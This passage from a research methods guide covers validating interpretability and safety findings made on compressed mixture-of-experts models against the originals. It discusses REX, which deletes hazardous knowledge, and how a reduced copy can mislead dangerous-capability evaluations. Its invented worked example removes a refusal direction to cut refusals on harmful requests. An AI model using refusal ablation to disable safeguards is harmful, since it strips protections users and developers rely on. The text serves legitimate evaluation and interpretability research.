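Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, created an extreme case on purpose. Their method, REX, moves hazardous knowledge into new experts that a developer can delete before releasing the model:

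1. It counts how often the router selects each expert on hazardous text and on general text, and copies the experts with the largest difference. It also scales down the experts it copied from.
2. It continues training. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text only the old ones. On general text the router can't select the new experts, so the old ones learn to manage alone and gradually lose the hazardous knowledge.
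3. Two extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and everything else to the old ones.
4. It deletes the new experts and briefly trains the remaining weights to remove what is left.

Deleting the new experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, by 48.4 points, while accuracy on MMLU changed by less than 3 points. Someone who received only the reduced model would see good general scores and little hazardous knowledge, and might conclude that the full model was harmless too.

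The reduced model's score also stayed low after Jin and colleagues trained the full model further. They put the new experts back, fine-tuned the full model on 250 million tokens, and then deleted the experts again. The reduced model's WMDP-Bio score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with 83.2% for the model they started from. A version treated with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge without deleting experts, went from 44.1% to 78.3% under the same fine-tuning. Because the new experts were present during fine-tuning, this result doesn't show how much knowledge would return if someone fine-tuned the reduced model alone.

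Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary models don't store knowledge this neatly, and REX needed special training to separate it. But accidental losses can be even larger. One of Yamaguchi and colleagues' copies of Qwen3 calibrated on medical data lost almost all of its ability to write programs. A test of whether that copy could write malicious software would probably find that it couldn't, but the result wouldn't show whether the original could.

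When a compressed copy fails a test of a dangerous ability, it helps to test a harmless ability that the dangerous one depends on. If the copy can't write ordinary programs, its failure to write malicious ones is uninformative. A copy that passes the harmless test may still have lost hazardous knowledge, since REX removes such knowledge while leaving general scores almost unchanged. Quantized copies keep all their experts, but at 2 bits they can lose most of their ability to solve hard problems, so their failures call for the same caution.

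Success on the compressed copy is much better evidence about the original than failure is. One-shot pruning and quantization add no knowledge, so if the copy repeatedly answers difficult questions that it couldn't guess, the original almost certainly has the knowledge too, though it may still refuse to answer.

### A procedure

1. **Write down the claim first, with the name of the model it is about.** If it is about a particular compressed file, that file is the right one to study. If it is about MoE models in general, several small uncompressed models are better than one compressed large one.

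2. **Match the copy to the claim.** For claims about experts, that means a quantized copy with all of them, at 8 bits if it fits. A pruned copy can serve for a first search, provided the group keeps a list that matches the new expert numbers to the old ones. Merged copies are suitable mainly for studying merging.

3. **Compare the outputs on fixed text.** Both models should read the same text instead of writing their own. If they disagree on 2% of next tokens, a 100-token answer has only about a 13% chance of coming out identical (0.98¹⁰⁰), and after the first difference the comparison is between two different texts. Total variation is a better summary than KL divergence when readers may compare reports. Felicio looked at pairs of compressed models tested on different models and text, whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. KL divergence ranked the wrong one as closer to its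 original in 11% of cases, and total variation in 1%.

4. **Compare the routing.** The simplest measure is the average number of experts per token that differ. Many papers give the Jaccard distance instead, which is the share of the experts selected by either model that the other didn't select. One swap counts as 2/9, or 0.22, when the router selects eight experts, but as 2/7, or 0.29, when it selects six. Sakthivel and colleagues' 4-bit DeepSeek-V2-Lite therefore has a larger Jaccard distance than OLMoE (0.130 against 0.114) even though it swaps fewer experts. For a pruned copy, every selection of a deleted expert counts as a difference.

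5. **Compare the activations that the study uses.** For a direction, that means the cosine similarity, the number of prompts, and the similarity between two halves of the prompts within the copy. For a probe, it means the scores themselves as well as the AUC. If the similarity is high, "no movement detected" is more accurate than "preserved", unless the group set an equivalence margin in advance.

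6. **Repeat the main intervention on the original.** A random sample of prompts is enough. The group shouldn't choose the prompts on which the intervention worked best in the copy, because some of those successes were luck. With 100 prompts, the margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 10 points. The control, such as a random direction or random experts, has to run on the original as well.

7. **Report what someone would need to repeat the work.** That includes:
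   - the exact revision of the file and of the original behind it;
   - the compression method, the share of experts removed, and who made the copy;
   - the bits for experts, attention, router and activations, with the group size;
   - the calibration set, including its languages and number of tokens;
   - the software version, the number of experts per token, and whether the gate weights are renormalized;
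   - the results of steps 3 to 6, and which claims the group tested on the original.

The intervention in step 6 matters most, because nobody has established how much agreement between a copy and the original is enough for a given claim. Across 16 quantized versions of OLMoE, changes in routing correlated strongly with the rise in loss (0.91), but Sakthivel and colleagues tested this directly and found that the routing changes caused very little of the rise at 4 bits. At 3 bits, *EAC-MoE* (2025) reports that imposing the quantized model's routing on the original did significant damage. Researchers have good reason to reject a copy that agrees poorly with the original, but they still need step 6 for one that agrees well, even though it is more likely to succeed.

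### Alternatives to compression

These are the options for studying Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, or something like it, without relying on a compressed copy:

| Option | Main cost | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Offloading | More than 244 GB of ordinary memory, and time | Not the model, but slow answers encourage short outputs and small samples |
| Rented cards | About $8 an hour for four | Not the model, but the bill limits how widely a group can search |
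| Hosted access to internals | Free on NDIF | The choice of model, and possibly its precision |
| A smaller uncompressed model | One 80 GB card | Everything that depends on size or on the particular model |

Offloading keeps the weights in ordinary memory and sends them to the GPU when needed. About 10 billion parameters are active for each token, or 20 GB at 16 bits. Sending them over a 50 GB per second connection takes 0.4 seconds, so a single 200-token answer takes about 80 seconds. Batching is far more efficient because sending the whole model once, which takes about five seconds, produces a token for every prompt in the batch. A batch of 150 prompts would get 200-token answers in about 16 minutes. That is too slow for an open-ended search but fast enough for repeating one intervention on the original.

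Renting GPUs is faster than buying them. GMI Cloud's *Which GPU Clouds Support Kimi K2 and the Latest Open-Source LLMs?* lists the company's price for an 80 GB H100 as $2.00 an hour. At that rate, the 64 accelerators that Moonshot AI recommends for Kimi K3 would cost $128 an hour. Software for inspecting such models has also improved. *vLLM-Lens* reads and edits activations while vLLM runs the model, and in its developers' tests it was about 20% slower than vLLM alone.

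Some studies still take a lot of compute. Training an SAE can require activations from billions of tokens. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* gives the example of 3 billion tokens, which would take about a year to process at 100 tokens per second and 28 hours at 30,000. Reaching the higher speed on a trillion-parameter model required changes to the serving software. A group that can't make such changes may have to train its SAE on a compressed copy and check the important features on the original.

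The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers avoid most of this work by keeping large models loaded for many people to share. Users can inspect and change every step of the computation, which commercial services don't allow. The catalog includes Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models. Users should check which version they are getting, because the DeepSeek-R1 family includes small dense models as well as the large MoE one, and a host may run a quantized copy.

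Experiments on a smaller uncompressed model, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, give exact results about that model. It is the best choice for developing a method or testing a claim that should hold across many models. But its experts and training differ from the larger model's, so no agreement test can match the two models expert by expert. A 4-bit copy of the larger model is at least an approximation of the model being studied.

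### A worked example

A group has one 80 GB card and 128 GB of ordinary memory. It suspects that a single direction controls refusal in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and that a few experts produce that direction. (The results below are invented.)

A half-size pruned copy would not fit at 16 bits, and it would lack half of the experts the group wants to survey. Qwen3-30B-A3B would fit uncompressed, but the group wants to make a claim about the larger model. The group therefore uses GPTQ to make a 4-bit copy from the 16-bit weights, keeps the routers at 16 bits, and includes refusals and harmless questions in the calibration set.

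The search on the compressed copy takes two weeks. The group computes a candidate direction in every layer and subtracts the part of each hidden state that lies along that direction. Removing the best candidate almost eliminates refusal, and the answers remain coherent. The group also finds ten experts whose removal makes the copy refuse noticeably less.

It then rents four cards for six hours, at a cost of about $48. On the same text, the copy and the original choose a different next token 3% of the time, and 92% of their selected experts match. The refusal directions have a similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.985 between two halves of the prompts within the copy, so the direction has probably turned a little. Finally, the group repeats the interventions on 150 randomly chosen harmful requests and counts refusals:

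| Intervention | 4-bit copy | Original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 96% |
| Remove the copy's direction | 10% | 27% |
| Remove the original's own direction | – | 12% |
| Disable the ten chosen experts | 71% | 88% |
| Disable ten random experts | 90% | 89% |

The group's claim about the direction holds in the original model, and they identified the right layer. The direction found in the compressed copy works less well on the original than the original's own direction, which is consistent with the small rotation between the two. Their claim about the experts does not hold, because disabling the ten chosen experts in the original has about the same effect as disabling ten random ones.

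The group can therefore write, "In Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, removing one direction lowered refusal from 96% to 12% of 150 harmful requests. We chose the layer using a 4-bit copy." About the experts, it can write, "In our 4-bit copy, disabling ten experts lowered refusal by 24 points. We did not find this effect in the original." If the group had not spent six hours on the original, both findings would have seemed equally well supported, and it could have made either claim only about its 4-bit copy.
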